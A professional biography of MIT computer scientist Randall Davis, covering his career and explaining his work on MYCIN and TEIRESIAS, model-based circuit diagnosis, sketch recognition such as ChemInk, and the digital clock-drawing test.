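# Randall Davis: a professional biography, from Stanford expert systems to MIT CSAIL

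## Education, posts, honours and present position

Randall Davis is a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he joined the faculty in 1978. He works on artificial intelligence and became known for his research on expert systems, a major area of the field in the 1970s and 1980s. His career is of interest largely for how widely it has ranged since then. He has worked on rules taken from physicians, faults in electronic circuits, software that interprets hand-drawn sketches, and DCTclock, which scores a drawing of a clock for signs of cognitive impairment. He was also president of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) and advised a federal court on software copyright.

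### Expert systems and the Stanford group

An expert system, also called a knowledge-based system, is a program that reaches specialist-level conclusions in a narrow field by applying knowledge its builders obtained from human experts. It stores this knowledge in a knowledge base, and a separate procedure draws conclusions from it. Many early systems stored their knowledge as if-then rules, which state what conclusion follows when certain things are true of a case, often with a number for how strongly it follows.

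Davis trained in the Heuristic Programming Project, a laboratory in Stanford's computer science department. Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist, and Joshua Lederberg, a geneticist, started it in 1965 as the DENDRAL project. Bruce Buchanan joined shortly afterwards and came to share the leadership. By 1980 the group had about fifty faculty, staff and graduate students, according to *The Stanford Heuristic Programming Project* (1980), which its staff wrote for the first issue of *AI Magazine*. Several federal agencies, including the Defense Department's research agency ARPA and the National Science Foundation, funded the research, with contributions from industry.

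DENDRAL, the oldest of the group's programs, helped chemists work out the structure of an unknown compound from a list of its atoms and the way the molecule broke up in a mass spectrometer, an instrument that bombards molecules with energy and records the pieces. The "if" half of each rule described an arrangement of atoms, and the "then" half described how that arrangement comes apart. The staff concluded from DENDRAL that to solve hard problems as well as an expert, "a program must have the knowledge of an expert". If a system's power lies mostly in its knowledge base, somebody has to get the knowledge out of the experts and into the machine, and the staff regarded this as the bottleneck in building such systems. Davis's doctoral program TEIRESIAS was meant to ease that bottleneck by helping an expert find and repair gaps in another program's knowledge base.

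The group used MYCIN, a program that diagnosed meningitis and blood infections, to show the practical benefit of keeping the knowledge base separate from the reasoning procedure. MYCIN reasoned backwards from a possible conclusion, looking for rules that would establish it and asking the physician for the facts those rules needed. Because this procedure was not specific to infections, the group could take out the medical knowledge, call the remainder EMYCIN (for "essential MYCIN"), and put different knowledge in. One resulting program, PUFF, interpreted lung function tests, and the Pacific Medical Center was using it routinely by 1980. Another, SACON, advised structural engineers on how to set up a complicated analysis package. The staff reported that SACON did as well as a human consultant, but only on the limited set of problems they had chosen at the start.

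The group saw these programs as experiments as much as products. Its staff called AI "largely an empirical science", in which one builds a program around a plausible answer to a question, alters it, tries it on new problems and sees where it fails. They wanted to learn how to represent, use and acquire knowledge, how to explain a program's reasoning to its user, and what tools would make the next system easier to build. By 1980 they had also begun a project with IBM to diagnose computer faults from models of how the machines are built and what their parts are for, rather than from rules about particular malfunctions. Davis, who had left by then, pursued a similar idea at MIT.

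### Degrees and posts

Davis graduated summa cum laude from Dartmouth College in 1970 and was a member of the honour society Phi Beta Kappa. He received his doctorate in artificial intelligence from Stanford in 1976. These dates, and most of the later ones, come from *Randall Davis*, his biography on the website of MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL).

That biography omits the two years between his doctorate and his arrival at MIT. He seems to have spent them at Stanford, most likely as a postdoctoral researcher. Papers he published in 1977 give a Stanford address, and a Chaim Weizmann Postdoctoral Fellowship for Scientific Research helped support work that he began there and continued at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. The exact dates of the fellowship are uncertain.

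In 1978 he joined MIT's Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science, where he has remained. He held the Esther and Harold Edgerton chair from 1979 to 1981 and became a full professor in 1989.

He also held three management posts at the laboratories where MIT does most of its AI research. He was associate director of the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory from 1993 to 1998. MIT later merged that laboratory with its Laboratory for Computer Science to form CSAIL, where Davis was a research director from 2003 to 2007 and associate director from 2012 to 2014. MIT's two biographies of him give the titles and dates of these posts but don't describe his duties, and neither lists a term as director.

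In 1995 AAAI elected Davis to a two-year term as president, and he joined the Scientific Advisory Board of the US Air Force, a body of outside experts on which he sat until 1998. He was also associate director of the AI Laboratory throughout his presidency. After his board and laboratory posts ended, he chaired a National Academy of Sciences study of intellectual property in the digital age from 1998 to 2000.

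According to an older MIT CSAIL biography, also titled *Randall Davis* and written in 2003 or soon after, he had consulted for organisations including the computer makers Digital Equipment and IBM, the insurer Aetna and the oilfield-services company Schlumberger. It also credits him with helping to found three software companies. He sat on the editorial boards of two journals, *Artificial Intelligence* and *AI in Engineering*, and of the MIT Press series in AI.

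The two biographies show roughly how his work changed. In the older one, he is a contributor to knowledge-based systems with some 50 articles, and his group is building sketch-based tools, mainly for computer-aided design and for recording the reasons behind a design. In the 2023 one, he has more than 100 articles, his fields are human-computer interaction and knowledge-based systems, and the group's software is meant to understand people "as they sketch, gesture, and talk". If the earlier count was current when he or MIT published it, he wrote about half of his articles after the first fifty or so had earned him a reputation in expert systems. Such counts are often out of date, however, so the change of subject is the safer inference.

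### Honours and doctoral students

Davis's first two honours came from outside the universities. In 1984 *Science Digest*, a popular magazine, listed him among the top 100 American scientists under the age of 40. In 1986 the Boston Computer Society, an association of computer users, gave him its AI Award for his contributions to the field. Expert systems were attracting wide public attention in those years, and Davis did some public explaining of computing himself. He appeared on television programmes including *The MacNeil/Lehrer Report* and had a major role in the pilot of an educational series about personal computers.

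Davis became a founding fellow of AAAI in 1990. The fellowship is for people who have made "significant, sustained contributions" to artificial intelligence, usually over at least ten years. AAAI lists more than seventy fellows for 1990, the first year, including Feigenbaum, Buchanan, Marvin Minsky, John McCarthy and Geoffrey Hinton. The list gives a reason for most fellows from 1992 onwards but for none from 1990, so there is no official statement of which part of Davis's work earned him the fellowship. By then he had done both his expert-systems research and a decade of work on diagnosis.

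The Air Force awarded Davis its Decoration for Exceptional Civilian Service for his work on its Scientific Advisory Board. The award recognises his advice to government and is little indication of the quality of his research.

MIT gave him the Frank E. Perkins Award in 2003 for his advising of graduate students. Academic Tree's *Randall Davis*, an entry in a user-edited genealogy of researchers, names five of those students: Reid Simmons (at MIT from 1980 to 1988), Brian Williams (1989), Ozlem Uzuner (2005), T. Metin Sezgin (2006) and Tracy Hammond (no year given). These dates place his doctoral supervision across more than two decades, but the list is unlikely to be complete, and the gap between 1989 and 2005 probably reflects missing entries.

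### Position in late 2026

Davis was still a professor at MIT in the autumn of 2026. The most recent evidence is the *Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science* entry in MIT's online catalogue, which on 25 October 2026 listed him as Professor of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science, with no note of leave.

Davis's plain title means more than it might elsewhere, because MIT labels its older faculty carefully. Professors who have given up tenure but still work, such as Barbara Liskov and Ronald Rivest, have the title "post-tenure", and retired professors are listed separately as emeriti. MIT also updates these labels. The previous edition of MIT's *Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science* listed John Guttag and Gerald Sussman as ordinary professors and Berthold Horn as post-tenure. By October 2026, Guttag and Sussman were post-tenure and Horn was emeritus,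 while Davis's title had not changed.

The earlier edition, copies of which were still in circulation in August 2026, has the note "On leave, fall" beside Davis's name. It lists Vincent Sitzmann as an assistant professor, while the later edition lists him as an associate professor, a rank he reached on 1 July 2026, according to MIT EECS's *Department of EECS Announces 2026 Promotions*. The earlier list is therefore almost certainly from the bulletin for the academic year 2025–26, which MIT published in August 2025, according to its *About the Bulletin* (2025), and this places Davis's leave in the fall of 2025.

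MIT HCI, the institute's human-computer interaction group, lists Davis as the instructor of a spring 2026 course on intelligent multimodal user interfaces. Students read the original research papers and build software that combines inputs such as speech, vision and pen, work close to the description of his own group's research. According to MIT Jameel Clinic's *Randall Davis*, in April 2026 he was also a principal investigator (the head of a research project or group) at the clinic, MIT's centre for AI in health.

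Other pages about him are less reliable guides to the present. CSAIL last updated its biography in February 2023, and the latest event in it is from 2021, when *Time* named DCTclock one of the year's best inventions. The lack of anything newer is a sign that nobody has revised the page, and shouldn't be taken as evidence that he has retired. MIT ILP's *Prof. Randall Davis*, a page from the office that deals with companies, still lists him as associate director of CSAIL. That title is almost certainly out of date, because MIT CSAIL says he left the post in 2014 and the newest project on the ILP page is from December 2017.

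## Stanford research and the case for explicit knowledge

At Stanford, Davis worked on how to expand and correct MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on treating infections. By 1975 its builders had written about 200 rules by hand, and they knew the field was too large and changed too fast for anyone to write a complete set. Adding a rule usually took both a medical expert and a programmer. When MYCIN gave bad advice, somebody had to work out which rule was wrong or missing. Davis proposed that a program should store its knowledge in a form that people can read and the program itself can examine.

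### MYCIN and the choice of rules

MYCIN often had to recommend antibiotics before the laboratory had identified the organism. A specimen may show growth within 12 hours, but identification takes 24 to 48 hours or more, and the physician may have to start treatment before then. *Production Rules as a Representation for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program* (Davis, Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1975) explains why MYCIN's medical knowledge took the form of if-then rules. Edward Shortliffe was in Stanford's Department of Medicine.

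One MYCIN rule concerns primary bacteremia, an infection of the blood. If the patient has this infection, the culture came from a normally sterile part of the body, and the organism probably entered through the gut, then the organism is *Bacteroides*, with a certainty factor of 0.7. A certainty factor resembles a probability but follows different arithmetic. MYCIN multiplies the certainty of the rule's least certain condition by the rule's own factor. If the physician is sure of the first two conditions but only 0.6 sure of the third, the conclusion gets 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. MYCIN adds up the evidence for and against each hypothesis separately and takes the difference. It treats a result between −0.2 and 0.2 as unknown.

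Rules had two main advantages for this work. Each rule states all its own conditions and never calls another, so an expert can add one without rewriting the rest. Their fixed format also lets other parts of the system read them. MYCIN could translate a rule into English, and a physician could ask why it had requested a piece of information or how it had reached a conclusion. Davis and colleagues thought that a statistical program would explain its conclusions poorly, because it could list a disease, its symptoms and some probabilities but would have no line of reasoning to show. They conceded that such programs can outperform human experts where reliable data exist, but doubted that the methods suited a field that depends so much on judgement.

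They also listed the drawbacks of rules. A rule with more than about six conditions became unwieldy. Experts found it hard to break a sequence of steps into separate rules that work backwards from a goal. Contradictions were hard to detect because a long chain of inexact rules can conflict even when no two of them plainly disagree. The method also assumed that experts can recognise pieces of their own knowledge and state them as rules.

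### How TEIRESIAS corrected a knowledge base

Davis built TEIRESIAS so that an expert could correct MYCIN without going through a programmer. He named it after the blind seer in *Oedipus the King*. It is uncertain who formally supervised his thesis on it. Buchanan is the most likely supervisor, since he wrote with Davis about MYCIN in 1975 and about the main idea behind TEIRESIAS in 1977.

A correction starts with a case that MYCIN got wrong. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) includes a session from December 1975 in which MYCIN had named *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* as likely causes of a patient's infection. The expert said that *Pseudomonas* was wrong and that two other organisms were missing.

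TEIRESIAS worked back through its record of the rules MYCIN had used. It first displayed the rule that had led to *Pseudomonas*. This rule applied only if the organism's category was unknown. The expert replied that MYCIN should have been able to place the organism in the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family of bacteria. TEIRESIAS then displayed two rules that could have led to this conclusion but had failed. The expert judged both rules correct and agreed that neither should have applied to this patient, so a rule had to be missing. TEIRESIAS prompted the expert for one that would put the organism in that category.

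Davis thought this narrowing helped the expert greatly. It is hard to state everything one knows about blood infections, but much easier to say what knowledge would have prevented a particular mistake. The narrowing also helps the program interpret the answer, because the new rule must reach a known conclusion and apply to the patient in question.

After the expert types the rule, TEIRESIAS interprets it, compares it with similar rules, prompts the expert for a reason for adding it, and runs the case again. In the 1975 session, one new rule corrected all three errors. With the category known, the *Pseudomonas* rule no longer applied, and another rule could identify the two missing organisms. The result is less impressive than it looks, because Davis had created the fault by deleting a rule from MYCIN. TEIRESIAS also addressed its user as "Dr. Davis", so he was probably playing the expert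 himself.

### The investment example

In the paper *Meta-Level Knowledge*, first published in 1977, Davis and Buchanan used an example about investment advice to show how TEIRESIAS interprets a new rule. They created the example by replacing medical terms with financial ones in sessions that used MYCIN's knowledge, so it isn't evidence that TEIRESIAS was ever used in finance.

The expert types a rule, which the program labels RULE383. If the client is in the 50% income tax bracket and is following market trends carefully, the conclusion, with a strength of 0.8, is that the client should invest in high technology.

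TEIRESIAS misreads this at first. It gets the tax bracket right but turns the second condition into two others, that the market has recently been rising and that the client manages his assets carefully. Such mistakes occur because it relies on keywords and has no grammatical parser. It notes what each keyword might refer to and uses them to fill the blanks in a standard clause. The expert corrects the result with an editor, which can offer the next most likely reading of a clause.

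TEIRESIAS chooses between readings using a rule model, a statistical summary of existing rules that reach the same kind of conclusion. The model in this example covers six rules about where to invest. It lists the attributes that usually appear in their conditions, such as the rate of return, and those that tend to appear together. TEIRESIAS scores each reading on how well it fits the expert's words and the model, and gives more weight to the model.

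TEIRESIAS then uses the same model to check whether the corrected rule looks typical. According to the model, rules that mention a client's tax bracket and how closely the client follows the market tend to mention investment experience too. The new rule doesn't, so TEIRESIAS points this out and offers to write the extra condition. When the expert accepts, it proposes that the client's experience is moderate, because the expert had already described this client that way and the rule must apply to this client to correct the error. The completed rule recommends high technology, with a strength of 0.8, for a client in the 50% bracket who follows the market carefully and has moderate experience. Davis and Buchanan noted that the guess may be too narrow, since the expert might have wanted a more general condition.

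In the original medical session, the expert gave two conditions, a primary bacteremia and a sterile culture site, and the conclusion was Enterobacteriaceae. The missing condition was that the organism had entered through the gut. TEIRESIAS split both of the expert's conditions and produced four clauses, while the investment version has three.

The suggestion about the missing condition also had little statistical support. TEIRESIAS showed the expert a message that "most rules" with the first two attributes also mention the third. In the medical model, Davis gives this pattern a strength of 1.23. Each strength appears to be the sum of the certainty factors of the rules that fit the pattern, and among the six rules, only a pair with factors of 0.33 and 0.90 adds up to 1.23. If that reading is correct, "most rules" referred to no more than two rules.

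### Four kinds of meta-level knowledge

Davis and Buchanan called what TEIRESIAS had about MYCIN's rules meta-level knowledge, meaning knowledge about knowledge. They described four kinds.

Rule models describe what rules on a given topic usually contain. TEIRESIAS computes these models itself and recomputes the relevant ones whenever someone changes the knowledge base, so each correction can improve how the program handles the next one.

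Schemata describe how the program stores each type of object: what information an entry needs, where to get it, and which other lists have to change when somebody adds one. In another example with substituted terms, the expert mentions a company, Georgia-Pacific, that is not in the knowledge base. TEIRESIAS uses the schema for stocks to ask where the shares trade and what their risk classification is. When the expert enters the name of a stock exchange as the risk classification, TEIRESIAS rejects the answer. It also asks which of four lists of stocks should include the new one.

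Function templates give the order and type of the items in a clause. The template for the test SAME, for example, has places for an object, an attribute and a value. TEIRESIAS uses templates to build clauses from the expert's words. It also uses them to take existing clauses apart when gathering the statistics for its rule models.

Meta-rules are rules about which other rules to use. MYCIN normally collected every rule relevant to a question and tried them all. With meta-rules, it first checked for advice about that list, then shortened or reordered it. If a culture comes from a site that is not sterile, one meta-rule removes the rules that infer the organism's identity from organisms found earlier. (Davis and Buchanan's prose summary has "sterile" here, but the rule itself and the 1975 version both have the opposite.) For a pelvic abscess, another meta-rule suggests, with a strength of 0.4,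 trying rules that mention Enterobacteriaceae before rules that mention gram-positive rods, another group of bacteria.

A programmer could get the same order by giving each rule a priority number, but a meta-rule also records the reason for the order, and keeps it in one place. It selects rules by their content, so nobody has to update a list of names after editing them. In principle there can also be meta-rules about meta-rules, though Davis and colleagues had not needed any by 1975. MYCIN didn't strictly need even the first level, because no question then involved more than about 30 rules and the program could try them all. The case for meta-rules rested on much larger knowledge bases that people had yet to build. Davis continued to make that case after he moved to MIT. *Meta-Rules* (Davis, 1980) examines when it is worthwhile for a program to reason about its own choice of steps.

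### How far the system was tested

In a preliminary evaluation in 1974, Shortliffe found that MYCIN agreed with a panel of experts on roughly 73% of a randomly chosen set of patients. This result is evidence for MYCIN's rules, but it doesn't show whether TEIRESIAS helped anyone write them.

The evidence on TEIRESIAS is much weaker. Davis gave his fullest account of it in *Knowledge-Based Systems in Artificial Intelligence*, written with Douglas Lenat. Lenat's half of the book describes AM, a program that looked for interesting concepts in mathematics. *Conclusions* (1980), a draft of the last chapter on TEIRESIAS, calls the program "still quite rough" and states that no users had tested it rigorously. TEIRESIAS and MYCIN together needed more memory than the available computers had, and they ran too slowly. The draft leaves open whether an expert would find the program's suggestions helpful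 or merely irritating, and compares it to an overeager student who keeps trying to guess what the instructor will say.

The plan to do without the programmer faced a more basic difficulty. New experts needed time to learn to see their field in MYCIN's terms. During that time, a human assistant often had to reinterpret their statements as well as translate them into code. TEIRESIAS could not do this reinterpreting, and the draft concedes that automating it would require solving problems already known to be hard.

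Another weakness was that rule models assume the existing rules are correct and a good guide to future ones. Davis warned that the program may continue in the wrong direction where they are not. He also accepted that adding one rule at a time suits the later stages of building a knowledge base, when only a few rules are missing. At the start, whole areas of the subject are missing, so working with groups of rules makes more sense. He defended TEIRESIAS as a way to make progress in fields with too little data for a program to learn rules from examples.

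EMYCIN, the version of MYCIN without its medical knowledge, reused much of TEIRESIAS's rule editor. Buchanan wrote in *Research on Expert Systems* that claims about expert systems concern usefulness and understandability as well as performance. By that standard, Davis had shown that a program could make its knowledge understandable, but not yet that experts would find TEIRESIAS useful.

### What a knowledge representation is

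In 1993 Davis returned to the subject in more general terms with two MIT colleagues, Howard Shrobe and Peter Szolovits. They asked what a knowledge representation is and answered that it has five roles.

The first role of a knowledge representation is to be a surrogate. A program that plans how to assemble a bicycle has no wheels or chains inside it, so it must reason with stand-ins for them. The second is to commit its user to a way of seeing the world. MYCIN's rules treated diagnosis as links between evidence and diseases, whereas another medical program, INTERNIST, compared the patient with descriptions of typical cases. The third is to be a partial theory of intelligent reasoning, which defines which inferences are allowed and may recommend some over others. Logic allows a program to infer "A and A" from "A", then "A and A and A", but doing so isn't intelligent. The fourth is to make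 computation efficient by organising information so that a program can find what it needs. The fifth is to be a language in which people can express what they know without great effort.

TEIRESIAS had already dealt with some of these roles in practice. Its meta-rules recommend inferences, and its rule editor helps an expert express them.

The three also used the roles to answer Patrick Hayes, who had argued in 1979 that most of the theory of frames was new notation for logic. (A frame is a description of a typical object or situation.) They accepted that frames and logic overlap, but objected that Hayes had left out what a frame leads its user to notice and which inferences it encourages. Their objection is a good reason to study more than a notation's formal meaning, but it doesn't refute Hayes, who had deliberately limited his claim to a narrower sense of representation.

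Their most striking argument was that any person or program that reasons long and broadly enough about the natural world will eventually be wrong. Every representation of a natural object leaves something out, because anything other than the object itself differs from it in some way. Careful logic cannot repair a faulty description, since valid steps from a false premise can lead to a false conclusion. They made an exception for mathematical objects, which a computer can represent exactly. Because sound reasoning doesn't prevent all error, they thought it sensible to weigh the advantages and disadvantages of less strict methods, such as an expert's plausible guesses.

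The argument is too quick if it rests on omission alone. The statement "this patient has a fever" omits nearly everything about the patient, but if it is true, nothing false follows from it by sound logic. Errors can come from a false simplification, such as the convenient but untrue assumption, often made by engineers, that signals cross a circuit instantly. They can also come from a rule that applies because information is missing. MYCIN made its mistake about *Pseudomonas* this way. The rule responsible applied only because the organism's category was unknown, and the category was unknown only because Davis had deleted another rule. Since that inference was not sound in the logician's sense, the mistake doesn't illustrate the claim about sound reasoning.

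A narrower version of the argument holds. Useful descriptions of the natural world nearly always contain simplifications that are false in some cases, and a program that reasons widely enough is likely to encounter one of those cases, though a program with a limited task may never do so. Davis and his co-authors conceded that a well-chosen representation might even eliminate error for a specific task.

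Checking the rules in a hand-built knowledge base against one another is not enough, because a consistent set of rules can still be false or incomplete. TEIRESIAS could rank topics by the number and strength of their rules and prompt the expert to add to the weakest, but this was a poor guide to what was missing, because three or four rules may cover one topic completely while a hundred are too few for another. An attribute without a rule is not necessarily a gap either, since no rule could deduce a patient's name. Davis saw no easy way to find the gaps from the stored knowledge alone, so experts would have to go on testing the program with new cases and correcting it when it failed.

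## Research at MIT: diagnosis, sketching and the clock-drawing test

At MIT, Davis first worked on finding faults in electronic circuits, where a device's design supplies much of the knowledge a program needs.

### From rules to models of a device

A program built like MYCIN to diagnose electronics would use rules linking symptoms to broken parts. The rules would apply to only one kind of machine, writing them would take long experience of that machine's failures, and a small change to its design could make many of them wrong. *Diagnosis Based on Description of Structure and Function* (Davis, Shrobe and colleagues, 1982) proposed that the program work instead from a description of the device's parts, how they connect and what each one does. Davis wanted the program to find faults in unfamiliar machines as a skilled engineer can, by reading the circuit diagram.

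Researchers call this approach model-based diagnosis. The program predicts what the device should do, compares the prediction with the device's behavior, and identifies which parts could have caused any difference. It needs no record of earlier failures, so it can deal with symptoms nobody has seen before.

The usual automated method at the time was test generation, which finds inputs that would reveal a particular failure in a particular part. Davis objected that somebody must first choose the part and specify how it might be failing, which is mostly what an engineer with a broken machine is trying to find out.

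His program used two kinds of rule for each component. Simulation rules predict a component's output from its inputs, and inference rules work backwards from the output. An OR gate, for example, outputs 1 if either of its inputs is 1. If the program predicts inputs of 0 and 1 but the output is 0, either the gate is faulty or both inputs were 0. The program already predicted 0 for the first input, so it needs to investigate only the gate and whatever supplies the second input.

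### The circuit of multipliers and adders

The standard example in this field is a small circuit with three multipliers and two adders. Hamscher and Davis (1987), in *Issues in Model Based Troubleshooting*, worked through a version from Davis's 1984 paper. Walter Hamscher was a member of Davis's hardware troubleshooting project.

| Component | Inputs | Expected output | Observed output |
|---|---|---|---|
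| MULT-1 | 3 and 2 | 6 | not measured |
| MULT-2 | 3 and 2 | 6 | not measured |
| MULT-3 | 3 and 2 | 6 | not measured |
| ADD-1 | outputs of MULT-1 and MULT-2 | 12 | 10 |
| ADD-2 | outputs of MULT-2 and MULT-3 | 12 | 12 |

The program assumes at first that only one component is faulty. The wrong output depends on ADD-1, MULT-1 and MULT-2, so these are the suspects. The program checks them with a technique that Davis called constraint suspension in *Diagnostic Reasoning Based on Structure and Behavior* (1984). The program treats each component's normal behaviour as a constraint on the values at its terminals. For instance, an adder's output must equal the sum of its inputs, so the program can also work out a missing input by subtraction. For each suspect in turn, it drops that component's constraint, keeps all the others and looks for a contradiction.

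With ADD-1 suspended, all the multipliers produce 6. The observations then make sense if ADD-1 is adding 6 and 6 and getting 10.

With MULT-1 suspended, MULT-2 still produces 6 and ADD-1 still adds correctly. MULT-1 must therefore be producing 4, and this also fits the observations.

With MULT-2 suspended, MULT-1 produces 6, so MULT-2 would have to produce 4 to make the first output 10. ADD-2 would then add that 4 to the 6 from MULT-3 and get 10, but its observed output is 12. The program therefore rules out MULT-2, which leaves ADD-1 and MULT-1. Measuring the output of MULT-1 would distinguish between them, since 6 would indicate a fault in the adder and 4 a fault in the multiplier.

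The program treats any departure from normal behaviour as a fault, so it needs no list of the ways an adder or multiplier can break. It also works out what each remaining suspect component must be doing wrong. However, it will accept a misbehaviour that no real adder would show. SOPHIE, an earlier program for electronic troubleshooting, had a list of fault types for each component and could rule out a component when none of them fitted, a method that works only if the list is complete.

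### Faults that the circuit diagram hides

A circuit diagram shows the connections that the designer intended. A splash of solder can add an unintended one, called a bridge, between two neighbouring pins. A program that follows only the wires in the diagram will not include a bridge among the possible faults.

Davis (1983) explained in *Diagnosis via Causal Reasoning* that adding more connections to the model would create a different problem. Components can affect each other through heat and electrical interference as well as through wires. If the program considers every possible route, almost any component could be to blame, but it can never diagnose faults that depend on a route it omits.

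Davis proposed starting with the most restrictive assumptions and relaxing them only when no explanation fits. The program first assumes that the wiring is as drawn and that one component has failed. If that leads to a contradiction, it considers bridges. Later stages would cover signals travelling in an unexpected direction, several faults at once, timing errors, and mistakes in assembly or design. Davis called this order a plausible guess. The working program had models for only the first two stages.

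He demonstrated the method on a circuit that adds six-digit binary numbers, with one stage for each digit. The circuit gave 36 instead of 40 for 21 + 19. Only stage 1, stage 2 or one of the input wires to stage 2 could have caused this error. A second test, 1 + 19, gave 4 instead of 20, which only stage 4 or one of its input wires could have caused. Since the two lists had no part in common, no single failed component could explain both results.

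The program then looked for a bridge. In the type of chip Davis was modelling, two bridged wires both read 0 if either should be 0, so the program searched for a pair of wires, one from each list, in which each wire had wrongly read 0 in one test while the other was correctly at 0. It found two pairs, but a separate description of the physical layout showed that neither had neighbouring pins. It then examined the gates inside each stage and found four possible pairs, two of which had neighbouring pins. Two more sums, 0 + 4 and 4 + 0, ruled out one bridge and confirmed the other. The program carried out every step except choosing the tests, which Davis did by hand.

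A bridge is a small change on the physical board, but in the functional diagram it joins two distant points and acts like an extra gate. Davis concluded that diagnosis depends partly on finding a representation in which the fault is local. To find faults caused by heat, for example, a program would need a representation that shows which components are close enough to warm one another. This is an early, practical example of his 1993 point that every representation leaves something out.

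By 1984 he had tested the system on several circuit examples. These examples show that the method can find faults a simpler search would miss, but they do not show how often it would succeed on machines that had broken down in ordinary use.

### Several faults at once

In 1987 two papers extended the approach to devices with more than one fault. *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987) described a program called the General Diagnostic Engine (GDE) and used the same small circuit. Johan de Kleer worked at Xerox, and Williams was Davis's student at MIT.

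GDE looks for groups of components that cannot all be working. The wrong output shows that ADD-1, MULT-1 and MULT-2 are one such group. The correct output shows that ADD-1, MULT-1, MULT-3 and ADD-2 are another. If ADD-1 and MULT-1 were working, the first output of 10 would mean that MULT-2 had produced 4. If MULT-3 and ADD-2 were working too, the second output would then be 10, but it was 12.

Any diagnosis must include at least one component from each group. ADD-1 and MULT-1 belong to both, so either could be the only fault. The other minimal explanations are that MULT-2 is faulty along with either ADD-2 or MULT-3. For instance, if MULT-2 produced 4 and MULT-3 produced 8, the second output would still be 12. Davis's program correctly ruled out MULT-2 as the only fault, but MULT-2 could still be one of two faulty components.

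Five components allow 32 combinations of working and broken parts, and each extra component doubles the number. GDE keeps the search manageable by storing only the minimal explanations. It also chooses the measurement likely to leave the least uncertainty, which in this circuit is the output of MULT-1, using estimates of how often each component fails. De Kleer and Williams used a variation on Davis's idea of trying more likely faults first, but pointed out that nobody had yet developed a theory of the categories of failure.

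Raymond Reiter's *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (1987) gave the approach a general definition in logic. A diagnosis is a set of components for which the device's description is consistent with the observations if those components are faulty and all the others are working. The set must be minimal, meaning that no smaller set within it meets this condition. The theory covers any system describable in a suitable logic, including some medical cases. Reiter contrasted it with MYCIN, which relied on experts' experience, though he accepted that such experience matters in diagnosis.

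### The difficulty of building models

By the late 1980s Davis thought that the reasoning was largely understood and that the harder problem was building the model. Davis and Hamscher (1988) wrote in *Model-Based Reasoning*, a survey of the field, "We do not know how to model the behavior of complex devices."

The program can find only faults that its model can represent. If a metal track on a circuit board can crack, for example, the model has to include the track as a component. Hamscher and Davis suggested stopping at the level of detail that matters for repairs. If an engineer would replace a whole chip, modelling each of its transistors has little point. Deciding which interactions to leave out is harder. Two gates on a chip have almost no effect on each other through the power supply, but all the gates together may draw enough current to disturb it. Devices with memory are also difficult,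 because their behaviour depends on both earlier and present inputs.

Two other programs had handled systems of about 2,000 and 10,000 components. Hamscher and Davis attributed this largely to those systems' simple structure, with relatively few connections, most of them running in one direction. In his MIT thesis, *Model-Based Troubleshooting of Digital Systems*, Hamscher wrote that existing methods had not scaled to complex circuits. He judged that his own program had roughly the expertise of a human novice.

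Model-based diagnosis therefore removed only part of the bottleneck Davis had faced at Stanford. Engineers no longer had to supply a rule for every symptom, but somebody still had to decide what to put in the model.

### Sketches and gestures

In 1996 Davis called for more work on reasoning with diagrams. From about 2000 he worked mainly on enabling computers to understand the drawings that engineers and scientists often use to explain ideas. According to MIT ILP, his projects by 2003 included recognising hand-drawn diagrams of software and building a sketch recogniser that would work in several fields.

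A tablet records a drawing as a series of pen strokes, each of which is just a list of points. If a chemist draws a hexagon, the computer has to find the corners, divide the stroke into straight lines and recognise that they form a ring of atoms. It must also separate lines that represent chemical bonds from lines that belong to letters. Once it has a structure of atoms and bonds, it can apply stored knowledge of chemistry.

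In *Recognition of Hand Drawn Chemical Diagrams* (2007), Ouyang and Davis describe a program they built to interpret such drawings in stages. It first identifies likely symbols from their shape and appearance, then uses the surrounding symbols to choose between competing readings. Finally, it checks the molecule against the rules of valence, which govern how many bonds an atom can form. Carbon normally forms four, so if the program finds a carbon atom with five, it has probably misread something and can look for another interpretation.

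Ouyang and Davis ran the program with and without the chemistry to measure how much it helped. According to Heidenreich, who has published notes on the paper, the full program found 89% of the symbols, compared with 85% without the chemistry. It therefore missed about 27% fewer symbols. Of the symbols it reported, 86% were correct, compared with 81% without the chemistry. A symbol counted only if the program labeled it correctly and grouped the right strokes together. The gain is moderate, but it supports Davis's long-held view that a program performs better when it has explicit knowledge of its subject.

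*ChemInk* (Ouyang and Davis, 2011) presented a successor, and the drug company Pfizer was among the sponsors. ChemInk uses a conditional random field, a statistical model that labels related items together instead of one at a time. Whether a line is a bond may depend on its length, its angle to the next line and the letters nearby, and the model combines these clues. The program also learns from examples how to find corners, and it finds them almost perfectly in chemical drawings.

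ChemInk was 97.4% accurate, according to Heidenreich. At that rate per symbol, about four in ten drawings of a 20-symbol molecule would contain at least one mistake, assuming mistakes were independent. Users therefore need an easy way to make corrections. A later editing program from Davis's group let them relabel strokes or erase them by scribbling.

The developers also compared ChemInk with ChemDraw, a widely used program in which chemists build diagrams with a mouse and menus. Participants were on average more than twice as fast with ChemInk, according to the project's web page, MIT CSAIL's *ChemInk*, which describes the study as preliminary. Because the developers ran the study themselves, it is promising evidence of convenience but not a firm estimate of how much time working chemists would save.

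Davis's group extended the same idea to gestures. One project studied hand and body signals for controlling unmanned vehicles. Aircraft carrier crews already direct pilots with arm and hand signals, so an unmanned aircraft that recognised these signals could fit into the existing routine. Another project, the Digital Ouija Board, takes its name from the tabletop model of the flight deck that carrier crews use to keep track of aircraft.

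### The digital clock-drawing test

Clinicians have used clock drawing for decades to screen for cognitive impairment. They ask the patient to draw a clock face with all its numbers and set the hands to a particular time, often ten past eleven. The task is short but requires memory, planning and spatial skill. The clinician then scores the finished drawing, for example by checking whether all the numbers are there and the hands are in the right place.

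Davis developed a digital version of the clock-drawing test with Dana Penney, a neuropsychologist at Lahey Hospital. The patient uses a digital pen or a tablet, which records the position and time of each stroke. Two patients may draw equally good clocks, but one may have stopped for several seconds before drawing the hands. A paper drawing doesn't show this pause, which may be an early sign of difficulty. As with a chemical sketch, the software first has to work out what the strokes represent, in this case which ones form each number and which are the hands. It can then measure both the drawing and how the patient drew it.

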